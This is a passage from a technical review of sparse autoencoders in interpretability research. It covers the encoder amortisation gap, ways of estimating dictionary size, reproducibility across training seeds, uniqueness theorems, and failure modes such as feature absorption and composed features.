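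Better training cannot remove the gap completely. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no encoder of this form recovers every sparse combination exactly when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be on at once. Leaving out the bias, the argument goes like this:

1. When only feature 2 is on, unit 1 must output zero, so the input it receives from feature 2 must be zero or negative.
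2. When features 1 and 2 are both on, their inputs to unit 1 add up. Unit 1 must still output the exact strength of feature 1, so the input from feature 2 has to be exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each feature must affect its own unit and no other. That takes as many dimensions as there are features, and the vectors have fewer.

The theorem is consistent with the pilot's results because it concerns exact coefficients for every possible combination, while MMCS measures only the dictionary. An encoder can be somewhat wrong on many vectors, but its errors may still average out enough for the decoder to learn the right directions. O'Neill and colleagues made a similar point about earlier theorems in which ReLU autoencoders recover sparse features. Those theorems assume that the encoder starts near the true dictionary and that the features combine at random, and they allow occasional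 or small errors.

To measure the gap in practice, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, sparse coding with iterative inference scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoder on the coefficients and about 10% higher on the dictionary. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU can't output negative numbers, so this data may exaggerate the difference between the methods.

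Another of their experiments is fairer in this respect. They trained two encoders to predict the true coefficients. One had a single layer and the other had an extra hidden layer, and both ended in the same kind of nonlinear function. The encoder with the extra layer scored about 0.1 higher on MCC, and its advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that a powerful decoding algorithm might find features that are present in the activation vector but that the transformer itself can't use. The transformer's own neurons also read the vector through a weighted sum and a simple nonlinear function. O'Neill and colleagues considered this worry too restrictive, since many layers of computation produce a transformer's activations. On GPT-2, features from the encoder with an extra layer were easier to describe than those of the ordinary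 autoencoder. When a language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which new examples would activate the feature, the median F1 was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the autoencoder.

Iterative sparse coding also scored only about 0.6 on GPT-2, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. Whether or not they are right, the fact that a feature is easy to describe is weak evidence that the transformer uses it.

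### Is the encoder the bottleneck?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the encoder was the main problem by keeping the autoencoders' dictionaries and computing the coefficients with FISTA instead. On artificial data, this hardly improved recovery. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the coefficients almost perfectly, even with 10,000 features. The autoencoders' dictionaries pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no method of computing coefficients can make up for.

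These data were much harder than the pilot's, which may explain why the pilot's autoencoders learned excellent dictionaries and these did not. The theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering sparse lists from shorter vectors, compares the number of dimensions with k ln(N/k), where N is the number of features and k is how many are on at once. This quantity is about 23 both for the pilot, which had 512 features with about five on at a time, and for one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' main settings, which had 100 features with 10 on. But the pilot's vectors had 256 dimensions, while those in the other setting had 47. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery starts to fail when the number of dimensions is about twice k ln(N/k), so their data were right at that threshold and the pilot's were far above it. They also withheld certain combinations of features from training.

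In that setting, the MCC of classical dictionary learning with FISTA rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 vectors, while the autoencoders did not catch up however much data they had. But classical dictionary learning also failed with thousands of features. Its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, so going back to the method of the BERT study would not solve the problem at the scale of a language model.

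In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) worked on the coefficients and the dictionary together. They first extended the theoretical limit to most of the encoders now in use. When feature directions overlap, an encoder that computes each coefficient from a single weighted sum generally can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present. Their example is a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn looks the same. Statisticians call this explaining away. A hidden unit with one fixed threshold can't do this properly, because the weight it should give to one piece of evidence depends on the rest.

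Their own model, BeFOND, has no encoder. It adjusts its coefficients over several steps, in which overlapping features suppress one another, and it updates the dictionary to compensate for the slow learning of rare features. On artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it recovered more features than any autoencoder they compared it with, and it was better at detecting the rarest quarter. In a separate experiment, its lead grew as the features overlapped more.

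Nobody knows the true features of activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, so methods can only be compared indirectly on them. One test measures how well the single best dictionary element can tell two classes of text apart. With about 524,000 elements, BeFOND reached an accuracy of 78.9%, and the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same amount of data reached 77.4%. Another iterative model, which used a standard optimizer to learn its dictionary, reached only 75.1%. Vafaii and colleagues also described earlier results with iterative methods on language models as mixed. So iteration alone does not guarantee better features on a language model, which fits the finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues that learning the dictionary is the harder part. The two results are not independent, however, because David Klindt co-authored both papers and the 2024 paper with the original proof.

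## Choosing the dictionary size for a real language model

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could compare every dictionary they trained on artificial data with the true features and see which settings had worked. In a language model, nobody knows the true features or how many there are, yet the experimenter has to choose the number of dictionary elements before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this number, which is a setting of the method, from the unknown number of features in the model. A bad choice isn't obvious after training either, because a dictionary of almost any size reconstructs the vectors to some degree and contains elements that somebody can interpret.

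In their December 2022 report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed three signs that a dictionary is the right size, none of which requires knowing the true features. They looked for these signs first in the artificial data, where the right size was 512, and then in a small language model.

### Three indirect signs

The simplest way to estimate the number of features is to increase the dictionary size until dead units appear, and use that size as the estimate. While there are fewer units than features, a dead unit could lower the loss by representing a feature that no other unit covers. Once there are more units than features, the autoencoder no longer needs all of them.

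Sharkey, Braun and Millidge called another sign of the right size "loss stickiness". They trained autoencoders of each size with many different penalties α and looked for a range of α over which the losses hardly change. The idea seems to be that an autoencoder with the right elements reconstructs each vector from the same few elements even if the penalty changes slightly. For a single feature at strength 1, the best coefficient under the pilot's loss is 1 − α/2, so raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 only lowers it from 0.95 to 0.90. An autoencoder with too few elements has no such stable solution, so its reconstructions keep getting sparser and less accurate as α rises. They acknowledged that the plot of these losses was harder to use for finding the right size.

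The remaining sign is agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Arora and colleagues had compared reruns of their algorithm at a single size. Here the experimenter computes the MMCS between a dictionary and a larger one instead of the true features, averaging over the smaller dictionary's elements. The expected result depends on the size of the smaller dictionary:

- **Right size.** Its elements are the true features, which the larger dictionary also contains, so the score is close to 1.
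- **Too large.** It contains the true features and some surplus elements. If these are dead, they point in arbitrary directions and match the larger dictionary only by chance, with a cosine of about 0.2 in 256 dimensions. A dictionary that is half true features and half dead elements would score about 0.6.
- **Too small.** Some of its elements may be mixtures of features that often occur together. An even mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, which lowers the score.

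By this reasoning, the score should peak at the right size. Robert Huben, later a co-author of the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, objected that the results on artificial data showed no such peak. Scores were very high over a wide range of settings, including some with fewer elements than features, and the highest score seemed to come from a dictionary half the right size. Huben conjectured that a dictionary that is too small learns the most common features rather than mixtures, and that every larger dictionary contains those features too. In that case, the right size is the largest one that still scores high. But if the surplus elements in a larger dictionary are copies of true features instead of dead elements, scores stay high beyond the right size as well.

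### Features or mixtures in a small dictionary

Later experiments support Huben's conjecture in part. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single hidden unit on data with two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the unit learned only the more common one. When the rarer feature could occur only together with the common one, the unit mixed in some of the rarer feature. Its cosine similarity with the rarer feature was about a quarter of that with the common one, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help. When the features were merely correlated, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing.

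A test for mixing in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B added 64 new units to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old element contains part of a feature that now gets its own unit, the old element should lose that part and so move along the new unit's direction. The old elements moved more along the new units' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer elements, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

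Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested dictionaries of the wrong size on artificial data, and measured both recovery of the true features and agreement between runs of the same size. They used TopK autoencoders, which replace the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations for each vector. With 160 elements for 80 features, recovery was 0.95, but agreement was only 0.77, because different runs used the surplus elements differently. With 80 elements for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. All 800 features were equally common in that experiment, so there were no more common features for the autoencoder to favor. When they made some groups of features more common than others, the autoencoder used more of its elements for the common groups and recovered them better, as Huben's conjecture would suggest.

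On real models, a dictionary can be far too small even when many of its elements reappear in larger ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two elements as a match when their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70% of the elements in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

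Researchers still compare dictionaries of different sizes, but usually to check the features rather than to choose a size. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports a mean similarity of 0.940 between a smaller dictionary and one twice as large, both for layer 1 of a transformer trained on molecules. This is good evidence that most of the features aren't accidents of one training run, but it doesn't show that either dictionary is the right size.

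### A hundred thousand features in 256 dimensions

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge applied their three signs to a small GPT-style model with 31 million parameters, about a quarter of the size of the first GPT. They trained the autoencoders on about 15 million activation vectors from its second layer, each with 256 numbers. The signs disagreed:

| Sign | Result on the language model |
|---|---|
| Dead units | About 100,000 features |
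| Flat stretch in the losses | Large improvement at about 1,000 elements, flat from about 32,000, no confident estimate |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | No clear pattern |

An estimate of 100,000 features would mean about 400 per dimension, compared with two in the artificial data. If large models had the same ratio, their dictionaries would need millions of elements.

It may be possible to fit 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. With that many random directions, each typically has a cosine of about 0.27 with its closest neighbor, not much more than the 0.2 for 512 directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved bounds on how many dimensions a layer needs for a weighted sum to read off each feature approximately. When at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly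 that many are necessary. Doubling the total from 100,000 features raises the bound by only 6%, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. Whether 100,000 features fit in 256 dimensions therefore depends mainly on how many are active at once, which nobody had measured.

But the evidence for the number was weak. Dead units reliably indicate that a dictionary has more units than features only if units die solely because no feature is left for them to represent. A unit can also die because it started in an unlucky position or the penalty is too strong, and a surplus unit can stay alive by duplicating another. Researchers now commonly treat dead units as a training failure. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy for TopK autoencoders, an extra loss term that trains dead units to reconstruct what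 the active ones miss. With this term, dead units are no longer a very useful guide to dictionary size.

There was also too little data to learn so many features. If about five features were active in each vector, as in the artificial data, 15 million vectors would contain each of 100,000 features about 750 times on average, compared with nearly 150,000 times in the artificial data. Because some features are far rarer than average, many would hardly have occurred. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge later suspected that their autoencoders had been severely undertrained, which could explain why the dictionaries did not agree. Undertraining could also make dead units appear later and so inflate the estimate.

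### Two much smaller models

In their April 2023 update, Sharkey and colleagues used the harder artificial data already described and a smaller language model, which still had six layers but whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions instead of 256. The theory had not changed, but they dropped the loss-based indicator because their way of combining the two losses into one measure was poor and made full recovery hard to tell from partial recovery.

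Cunningham and Riggs wrote in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* that the original method had worked poorly on real models but that the update was promising, at least for extremely small ones. Success with a 16-dimensional model is weak evidence about ordinary language models because the model is so limited. Sharkey and colleagues listed testing larger models and finding a scaling law for how the number of features grows with the number of dimensions as next steps.

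The update also included the first look at what the dictionary elements represented. Sharkey and colleagues labeled 31 randomly chosen elements by reading the text that activated each one most strongly. Many of the labels are very specific. One element responds to the period after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr", another to the 9 in dates of the form 19xx, and another to commas after numbers. They labeled six elements as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, including one that responds both to an abbreviation for "equations" and to words about the brain. At least five others respond to things with no obvious connection, such as "parking" and "Im", or "rational" and "terrorist". One more seemed to be broken or dead.

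More than a third of the sample did not have a single clear meaning. The polysemantic elements may be mixtures of the kind described above, caused by too small a dictionary, but undertraining or a badly chosen penalty could also produce them. The clear labels are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that random directions in BERT often have readable top examples. Sharkey and colleagues planned to compare their dictionary elements with neurons and random directions but had not yet done so.

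In June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs followed their replication on artificial data with a replication on a small transformer. They trained a six-layer model with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP block. It was a poor language model, with a perplexity of about 170, equivalent to a uniform choice among 170 tokens. They trained the autoencoders on the activations of the 128 MLP neurons in its second layer.

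They plotted the similarity of each element to its closest match in a larger dictionary instead of looking only at average agreement. The scores formed two peaks. One group of elements had nearly identical counterparts in the larger dictionary, while another had scores between about 0.25 and 0.4. Huben found that simulated random vectors produce the same lower peak, so the elements in that group matched no better than chance.

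With 512 elements, most had a close counterpart. With 2,048, most did not, and many of those without one were never active, but more elements had a close counterpart than in the smaller dictionary. The MMCS does not show this increase because it averages over all elements. Suppose 450 of 512 elements match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.3, which gives an MMCS of 0.87. If 700 of 2,048 elements match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.3, the MMCS is only 0.52, although the larger dictionary has 250 more reproducible directions. Counting the close matches is therefore more informative than averaging the similarities of all elements.

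Longer training increased the agreement between dictionaries, but so slowly that Cunningham and Riggs could not tell whether they would ever converge completely. The number of elements with a similarity above 0.9 grew more noticeably. The learned directions were spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons, roughly as widely as random directions, so the autoencoder was not just finding individual neurons or small groups of them.

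When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge plotted their results by penalty and dictionary size, similar results lay along diagonal lines, as if larger dictionaries needed proportionally larger penalties. The replication also explained this pattern: the original code divided the L1 term by the dictionary size, so at the same nominal α, a dictionary with 100,000 elements had a penalty 100 times weaker than one with 1,000. Without the division, the same penalty worked over a wide range of sizes. The division is another reason to doubt the estimate of 100,000, because a weaker penalty at larger sizes would tend to keep surplus units alive.

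### Is there a right size to find?

All three signs rely on the assumption that the model has a definite list of features and that a dictionary of the right size would contain exactly that list. Leask and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey, who worked on the original pilot, tested this assumption in 2025. They called a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features can be divided into smaller ones).

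"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. It compared two sizes by "stitching" elements from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error falls if an added element carries information the smaller dictionary lacks. It usually rises if the smaller dictionary already represents that information, because the stitched autoencoder then adds it to the reconstruction twice.

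Both kinds of elements were common. In the dictionary of size 1,536, 657 elements had no close counterpart in the dictionary of size 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest elements in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller autoencoder's error was also considerably higher on text where this element was active. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. But the error kept falling with each doubling of the dictionary, by 18% at first and still by 6% at the last step, from 49,152 to 98,304.

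Larger dictionaries had a different defect. With enough elements available, the sparsity penalty favors elements that combine features, even if the model represents those features separately. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes by separate directions. A dictionary with six elements can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine elements can have an element for each combination, so it needs only one element to describe the same vector.

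To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 elements of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 elements and used about four to rebuild each element of the original dictionary. An element for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an element's parts, a language model picked the right element out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

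This result resembles Arora and colleagues' earlier finding that a biochemistry atom was roughly the sum of biology and chemistry. It shows that many elements of a large dictionary share parts with others, but not that they are only the sum of those parts. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the dictionary elements, and the rest may include something specific to Einstein.

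Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a canonical dictionary and that researchers should try several and choose the best for their task. This policy is reasonable, and researchers do follow it. For example, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for each size while keeping the other settings fixed. But a size chosen by task performance is not an estimate of how many features the model has.

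### The same size from different starting points

Even at a single size, the dictionary isn't unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the units of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. In an MLP block of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, two autoencoders with 32,768 units each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,072 units each shared 30%.

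The similarities again formed two groups, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Some of the unmatched units were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses directions that another run finds. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in each autoencoder, or about 11,500, still had no match in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries together therefore contained more than 100,000 directions that only one run had found. We can't tell how many features the model has by counting the live units of one autoencoder if another run would learn many different ones.

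The overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like the pilot's, were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model uses.

Song and colleagues thought this too pessimistic. Their TopK autoencoders, also trained on Pythia but with 16,384 units, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. This can't be compared directly with a shared fraction of 42%, because it averages similarities instead of counting those above a threshold. They also tested several settings and reported the ones with the highest agreement. Still, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above about 0.58, so much of the dictionary was reproducible. Common features were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of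 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same general pattern and recommends that researchers report stability across seeds along with reconstruction error.

Part of the instability comes from a few extremely large activation values, which make most of the variance in the middle layers of many language models lie along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that TopK autoencoders represent this direction with different elements in each run. These elements are only about 1% of the dictionary, but they dominate the ranking of elements by how much removing each one harms the model's predictions. In the worst-affected models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 elements recurred in another run. Removing the dominant direction from the training data and adding it back afterward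 raised the share in the affected models to between 73% and 99.5%.

The dominant direction can also make reconstruction loss a misleading guide to dictionary size. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. A plot of total reconstruction error could therefore look flat while the dictionary was still missing much of what the model represents. After Delisle and Tan's correction, between 44% and 68% of all dictionary elements recurred in another run, about the same as before the correction.

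An unmatched element is not necessarily meaningless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that different runs may cover the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. This helps reconstruction but not feature recovery, which requires the individual directions. Experimenters may be able to identify the stable directions with little compute, since Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, could largely predict them from six statistics of a single run. But stability alone doesn't make a direction a true feature. As *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a method must give consistent answers across runs to find the truth reliably, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

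### Larger dictionaries with a looser limit

Peng and colleagues defended the idea of a definite list of features. In their theory, a larger dictionary recovers more of that list, starting with the most common features, if the experimenter allows enough elements to be active at once. The experimenter doesn't need to find the exact size, because even a dictionary that is too small contains some of the true features.

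Increasing the dictionary size can cause feature splitting, in which several narrower elements replace a broad one. Peng and colleagues found that the broad element can return at still larger sizes. In their dictionary of size 512, one element responded to words starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab". At size 2,048, the closest element responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate element for "ab" had absorbed part of the general "a" direction. At size 131,072, a general element again responded to 95% of the "ab" words, and "ab" also had its own element.

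This loss in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders to use as many active elements as the largest one. So some problems that seem to come from the wrong dictionary size may come from too strict a limit on active elements. The combinations that Leask and colleagues found could have the same cause, since they used one sparsity penalty for all eight sizes, but Peng and colleagues did not rerun those experiments. They worked with embeddings of whole texts and suggested testing the residual stream next. They also used the elements of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true features when they decomposed the smaller ones, so that analysis can't show whether those elements would split in a dictionary ten times the size.

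## When sparse reconstruction finds the true features

A dictionary can rebuild every vector from a few elements even if those elements aren't the true features. The autoencoders of December 2022 found the true features in artificial data, but tests on one kind of data aren't enough to determine why they succeeded or how much the data could change before the method failed. Mathematicians have worked out strict conditions under which every sparse reconstruction must use the true features. Since 2024, several groups have used artificial data to show what can go wrong when these conditions aren't met.

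### What a uniqueness theorem guarantees

Reordering or rescaling the dictionary elements, with matching changes to the coefficients, always gives the same vectors. A sparse description of the data is therefore considered unique, or identifiable, if every other equally sparse description differs from it only in order and scale. This is enough for feature recovery, because the goal is to find the features' directions.

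Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a theorem of this kind in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* There are m true directions, and each vector combines at most k of them, without noise. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **No double descriptions.** Two different combinations of at most k features never produce the same vector. Mathematicians call this the spark condition. The three directions in a plane from the first section satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because f₁ + f₂ and −f₃ are the same vector. Random directions almost always satisfy it if there are at least 2k dimensions.
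- **Enough variety.** For every possible set of k features, the data include at least k + 1 vectors that combine exactly those features, at random strengths.

If a dictionary with m elements rebuilds all the vectors exactly, using at most k elements for each, then with probability one its elements are the true directions, up to reordering and rescaling.

The proof is easiest to see for k = 2. Vectors that mix features 1 and 2 lie in a plane. The second dictionary has only finitely many pairs of elements, so if there are enough vectors in the plane, one of those pairs must span it. Another pair must span the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only in the line of feature 1. A combinatorial lemma then shows that the two pairs share an element, which must lie on this line.

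With 512 features and five active at a time, there are about 290 billion possible sets of active features, so the theorem requires about 1.7 trillion vectors. The pilot succeeded with 15 million, which suggests that far less data can be enough.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) loosened the conditions in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. If the data contain a little noise, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. Each feature also only has to appear in a few combinations that have no other feature in common, so the data no longer have to include every combination.

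Their theorem also covers dictionaries with more elements than there are features, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If each feature appears in r sets, each surplus element can reduce the number of features the theorem guarantees by r − 1. When vectors combine several features, r is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the dictionary has twice as many elements as there are features. The pilot's autoencoders still did well with about eight times as many elements as features.

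Both theorems assume a dictionary that already reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit. Neither shows how to find one, or that gradient descent on a loss with an L1 penalty will find it. The assumptions are also hard to check. Deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large dictionaries.

### Why nonnegative activity helps

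The theorems above allow coefficients of either sign. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when activity can't be negative, to explain why individual neurons in the brain often respond to a single property of the world, such as an animal's location.

Suppose two independent factors e₁ and e₂ are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them plus a constant large enough to keep the activity from going below zero. A neuron that represents only e₁ needs a constant of 1. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance but needs a constant of 1.4, because e₁ can be at its minimum while e₂ is at its maximum. Its average squared activity, which Whittington and colleagues call energy, is 2.29, compared with 1.33 for the first neuron. They proved that among nonnegative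 linear representations with a fixed total variance, those with the least energy have at most one factor per neuron.

An L1 penalty would also favor the unmixed neuron in this example, since it penalizes average activity, which is 1.4 for the mixed neuron and 1 for the unmixed one. In their experiments, however, sparsity constraints alone did not separate the factors. They concluded that ReLUs help because they keep activity nonnegative, rather than because they make it sparse.

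A second theorem extends the result to a network that receives only mixtures of the factors. The published version was wrong, and Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it by adding assumptions, including that the neurons are a linear function of the factors. The corrected version doesn't apply to superposition, because it requires at least as many input dimensions as factors. It also requires the factors to be independent, and features in language often aren't.

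### A training algorithm with a proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves the strongest of the recent theorems about training a sparse autoencoder. The theorem applies to superposition and to a form of gradient descent, which the uniqueness theorems leave out.

In the version they analyzed, each unit has a weight vector of length 1 and a fixed negative bias, so it is active on only a small share of the data. At every step, the algorithm moves the unit's weight vector toward the data vectors that activate the unit, with stronger activations counting more, and then rescales the weight vector to length 1. If a unit's weight vector starts slightly closer to one feature than to the others, the unit responds more to data vectors containing that feature, and the updates move its weight vector even closer to that feature.

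Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every feature ends up with at least one unit pointing almost exactly in its direction. The proof requires that:

- each vector contains at most a small, fixed number of features;
- the features have random directions, are about equally common and are strong enough when present;
- no two features occur together often;
- the autoencoder has enough units.

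The limit on co-occurrence is the least plausible of these conditions for language. With n features, for any two features A and B, the share of vectors containing A that also contain B must be well below 1/√n. Chen and colleagues tested this with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where 1/√n is about 6%, and recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. In text, a feature for a particular month would presumably almost always occur with a general feature for dates.

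The theorem also requires a very wide network. If each vector contains three equally strong features, the number of units has to grow at least as fast as n^2.5, where n is the total number of features. For 256 features, that is about a million units if one ignores constants. The experiment used 2,048. One reason for the gap is that the proof treats each unit as if it learned alone. In an ordinary autoencoder, once one unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the error, which weakens the training signal for other units to learn it. The proof also leaves out the L1 penalty, and although it guarantees a unit for every feature, some units may not represent a feature.

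*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, finding that autoencoders without biases or an L1 penalty generally fail to recover the features fully unless features are so sparse that hardly any vector contains more than one. In one example, three directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

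But no sparse method would have returned the original strengths, because the three directions sum to zero. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore give the same vector with one fewer active feature. The example violates the spark condition, while the pilot's random directions in 256 dimensions almost certainly satisfied it. This may be why the pilot could recover features with about five active at once.

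*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives conditions under which autoencoders from two training runs must have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients. This happens if both reconstruct well, the elements they use together are close to perpendicular, and the combinations are varied enough, which rules out two elements that always occur together. On artificial data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, standard TopK autoencoders from different runs had an average similarity of 0.61. A version with negative coefficients, a five-step encoder and an extra term that pushes co-active elements apart reached 0.999. The true coefficients were negative half of the time, which put the standard version at a disadvantage. On activations from Pythia, adding the five-step encoder reduced agreement between runs.

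### When one feature implies another

The guarantees for superposition all depend on features combining in varied ways. A small example shows what happens when they don't.

Let A be a feature for fruit and B a feature for apples, with perpendicular directions of length 1. A occurs alone for pears and bananas, while B occurs only together with A. Whenever a feature is present, its strength is 1. Compare the true dictionary with one that replaces B by the direction halfway between A and B:

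| Input | L1 penalty with A and B | L1 penalty with A and (A + B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other fruit, vector A | 1 | 1 |
| Apple, vector A + B | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have two elements and reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the wrong one has a lower L1 penalty whenever the data contains any apples. Counting active elements instead of using L1 gives the same ranking, because the wrong dictionary represents an apple with one element instead of two. More data of the same kind can't help, since B never appears without A. The pilot's data included correlated features, but none that depended on another in this way.

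Varying the strengths of the features can help. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 2, a dictionary containing only A and the mixture A + B can't reconstruct the vector exactly, because it would need a coefficient of −1 on A, which the ReLU rules out. But a dictionary with room for a third element can include B for such cases and still use the mixture.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty falls steadily on the way from the right answer to the wrong one. Let δ measure how much of A the element for B has taken over. On an apple, the element for A then has a coefficient of 1 − δ, and the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. With elements of length 1, the L1 penalty for an apple is

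(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the "fruit" unit is active for pears and bananas but not for apples, an error known as feature absorption. The error is hard to notice from the inputs that activate the unit, because all of them are fruit.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the same word for a different error, in which a general direction replaces several specific ones. Suppose that k kinds of fruit are present at once, and that each has its own direction made up of a shared part and a distinctive part of size α. Let λ be the cost of one active element. Using an element for each kind costs λk and leaves no error. A single element for the shared part costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single element is cheaper if

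λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two kinds of fruit and approaches α² as k grows. The formula predicted where the change occurs to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings tested. A strong penalty can therefore erase fine distinctions.

### Composed features in two dimensions

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether autoencoders learn combinations of features instead of single features. They used four features in two groups, like two colors and two shapes, and every input had exactly one feature from each group. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, storing the colors as opposite directions along one axis and the shapes as opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the compressed vectors.

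The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as "green circle". Anders and colleagues varied the learning rate and the penalty over two orders of magnitude each without finding a reliable fix. Penalizing similar dictionary elements didn't help either, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four true directions.

Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. In the first version of the data, both features in a vector had the same strength, so every vector lay on a diagonal. One reader objected that such data contain no evidence of the original colors and shapes, and that finding four opposing directions was a success. The uniqueness theorem supports the objection, because the diagonals describe every vector with one element.

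The objection is weaker for another version, in which 75% of the vectors contained a single feature and so lay on the true axes. More autoencoders found the true features there, but many still didn't. The L1 penalty doesn't explain these failures. If all strengths are 1, the true dictionary has an average penalty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The diagonals have a penalty of 1.41 on every vector, because it now takes two diagonals to represent a single feature. The autoencoders that learned diagonals had missed the solution with the lower penalty. Another reader noticed that many of the autoencoders in the first experiment had also missed the best solution, and suspected that two dimensions leave too few ways out of a bad starting point.

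In the same discussion, one of the researchers who had replicated the pilot pointed out that with many more features and dimensions, the autoencoder had recovered the features perfectly in some settings. This fits what Anders and colleagues expected. If a combination takes one feature from each group, two groups of two features have four combinations and four features, but two groups of 50 have 2,500 combinations and only 100 features. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary doesn't have room for an element for each combination, and each combination is rare. Anders replied that the pilot's scores average over all features, so they might not reveal a few strongly correlated pairs that the autoencoder had merged. Nobody in the discussion knew of a test of this.

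### The wrong sparsity level

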